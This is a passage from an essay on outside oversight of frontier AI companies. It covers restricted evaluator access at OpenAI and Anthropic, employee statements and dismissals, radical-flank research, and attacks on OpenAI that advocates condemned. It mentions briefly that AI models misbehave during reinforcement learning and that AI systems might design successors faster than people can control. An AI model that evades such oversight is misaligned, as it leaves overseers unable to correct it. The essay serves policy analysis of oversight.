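In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of organisations but argues that the terms offer much less than Altman promised. None of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's safety tests and cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will examine how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz fairly compares this to contract work, though the work could still make the models safer.

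Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, criticises the same restrictions in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the access would help evaluators to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). That is plausible for the models they are allowed to examine, but Apollo may have no way to pursue a serious problem that lies outside the agreed questions.

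METR's position at Anthropic is much closer to what Amodei promised, but six people cannot inspect everything a frontier developer does. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks, to which Anthropic had compared itself, have whole teams of resident examiners. Bank examiners also have legal authority. Anthropic could still end METR's access, and METR's only recourse would then be publicity.

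### Pressure from employees

Employees can slow a company down by refusing to work, and they have information that outsiders would have to request. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including about 530 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They were especially concerned about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control.

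Fortune (2026) reports that the statement's signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told the magazine that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one later. Their position resembles the stag hunt described earlier, in which all players would hold back if they were sure the others would too.

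The statement was also a mild rebellion, since the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Staff take little risk when they sign a statement alongside their chief executive. Still, nearly a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous, so some may have feared consequences even for this. A threat to stop work on a particular model would have put more pressure on the companies and shown more convincingly how worried the employees were.

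Leaving may have had more influence than signing. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says that Amodei published his September essay after researchers quit Anthropic and voiced fears about existential threats. The Hugging Face attack had also become public by then, so the two effects cannot be separated.

Employees who help outside evaluators may put their jobs at risk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face review, and all three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Whatever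 the reason for the dismissals, other employees may decide it is safer to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell evaluators.

### Whether a radical wing helps moderates

Evaluators often worry that protesters will discredit them, while protesters sometimes claim they make evaluators look reasonable. Sociologists call a movement's more extreme wing its radical flank, and several experiments have tested how a radical flank affects support for moderates.

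*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same movement. The researchers varied the radical group's tactics and demands but kept the description of the moderate group the same. Participants supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as violence or property destruction. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with them more.

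The radicals themselves usually lose support. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people were less supportive of movements that used highly disruptive or harmful tactics, such as blocking roads. The two results are consistent if people can tell the moderates from the radicals, but when they can't, the moderates may share the blame.

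A study of a real protest is consistent with the 2022 experiments. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) used surveys of 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The researchers could not randomly assign people to hear about the protest, so something else might explain part of the link.

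These findings apply to AI only loosely. Many people already knew what environmental groups wanted, but few could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI or METR. The studies also measured public support for moderate groups, while an evaluator such as METR mainly needs companies to cooperate. Companies might prefer to deal with METR when the alternative is facing protesters, or they might become suspicious of everyone who talks about extinction.

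Some historical evidence suggests that powerful institutions can respond in the first way. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose as Black activism became more radical in the 1960s. But the donors were choosing between groups with broadly similar grievances and different methods. A company that wants to build superintelligence could fund or admit evaluators without moving any closer to the halt that Stop AI demands.

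Nonviolent public demands may be enough to improve an evaluator's bargaining position. Altman made his promise after months of bad publicity, and critics could quote it when OpenAI offered Apollo less. METR would find it hard to campaign against a company while working in its offices, so this pressure has to come from others.

### Violence and how advocates have responded

There have been threats and at least one serious attack. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a co-founder of Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member and appeared to have abandoned nonviolence. It had broken with him and warned the police and the AI companies.

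In April 2026 San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. The suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat server, and the group condemned the attack.

PauseAI and Stop AI are committed to nonviolence. Their first reason is that attacking people is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that violence by individuals would not stop AI, because other companies and countries would carry on and only governments can stop them all. He caused an outcry in 2023 by writing in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on large training runs, but has since stressed that he was talking about states enforcing an agreement.

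The 2022 experiments do not justify violence, even though violent tactics were among those that made moderates more popular. The participants read about two clearly separate groups and gave their opinions immediately afterwards, whereas PauseAI had to explain its connection with a man accused of arson.

Research on real conflicts also offers less support for violence. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied mass nonviolent campaigns against governments from 1900 to 2006 and found that an armed wing did not, on average, make success more likely and tended to reduce participation. Those campaigns mostly sought to overthrow a regime or end an occupation, so they are only distantly comparable to campaigns about AI, but a movement as small as PauseAI can hardly risk frightening people away.

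Violence would also make it harder for safety advocates to work with AI companies. A company that fears for its employees' lives has good reason to hide their names, restrict visitors and keep the locations of its buildings secret, but METR's researchers need to be able to talk to those employees.
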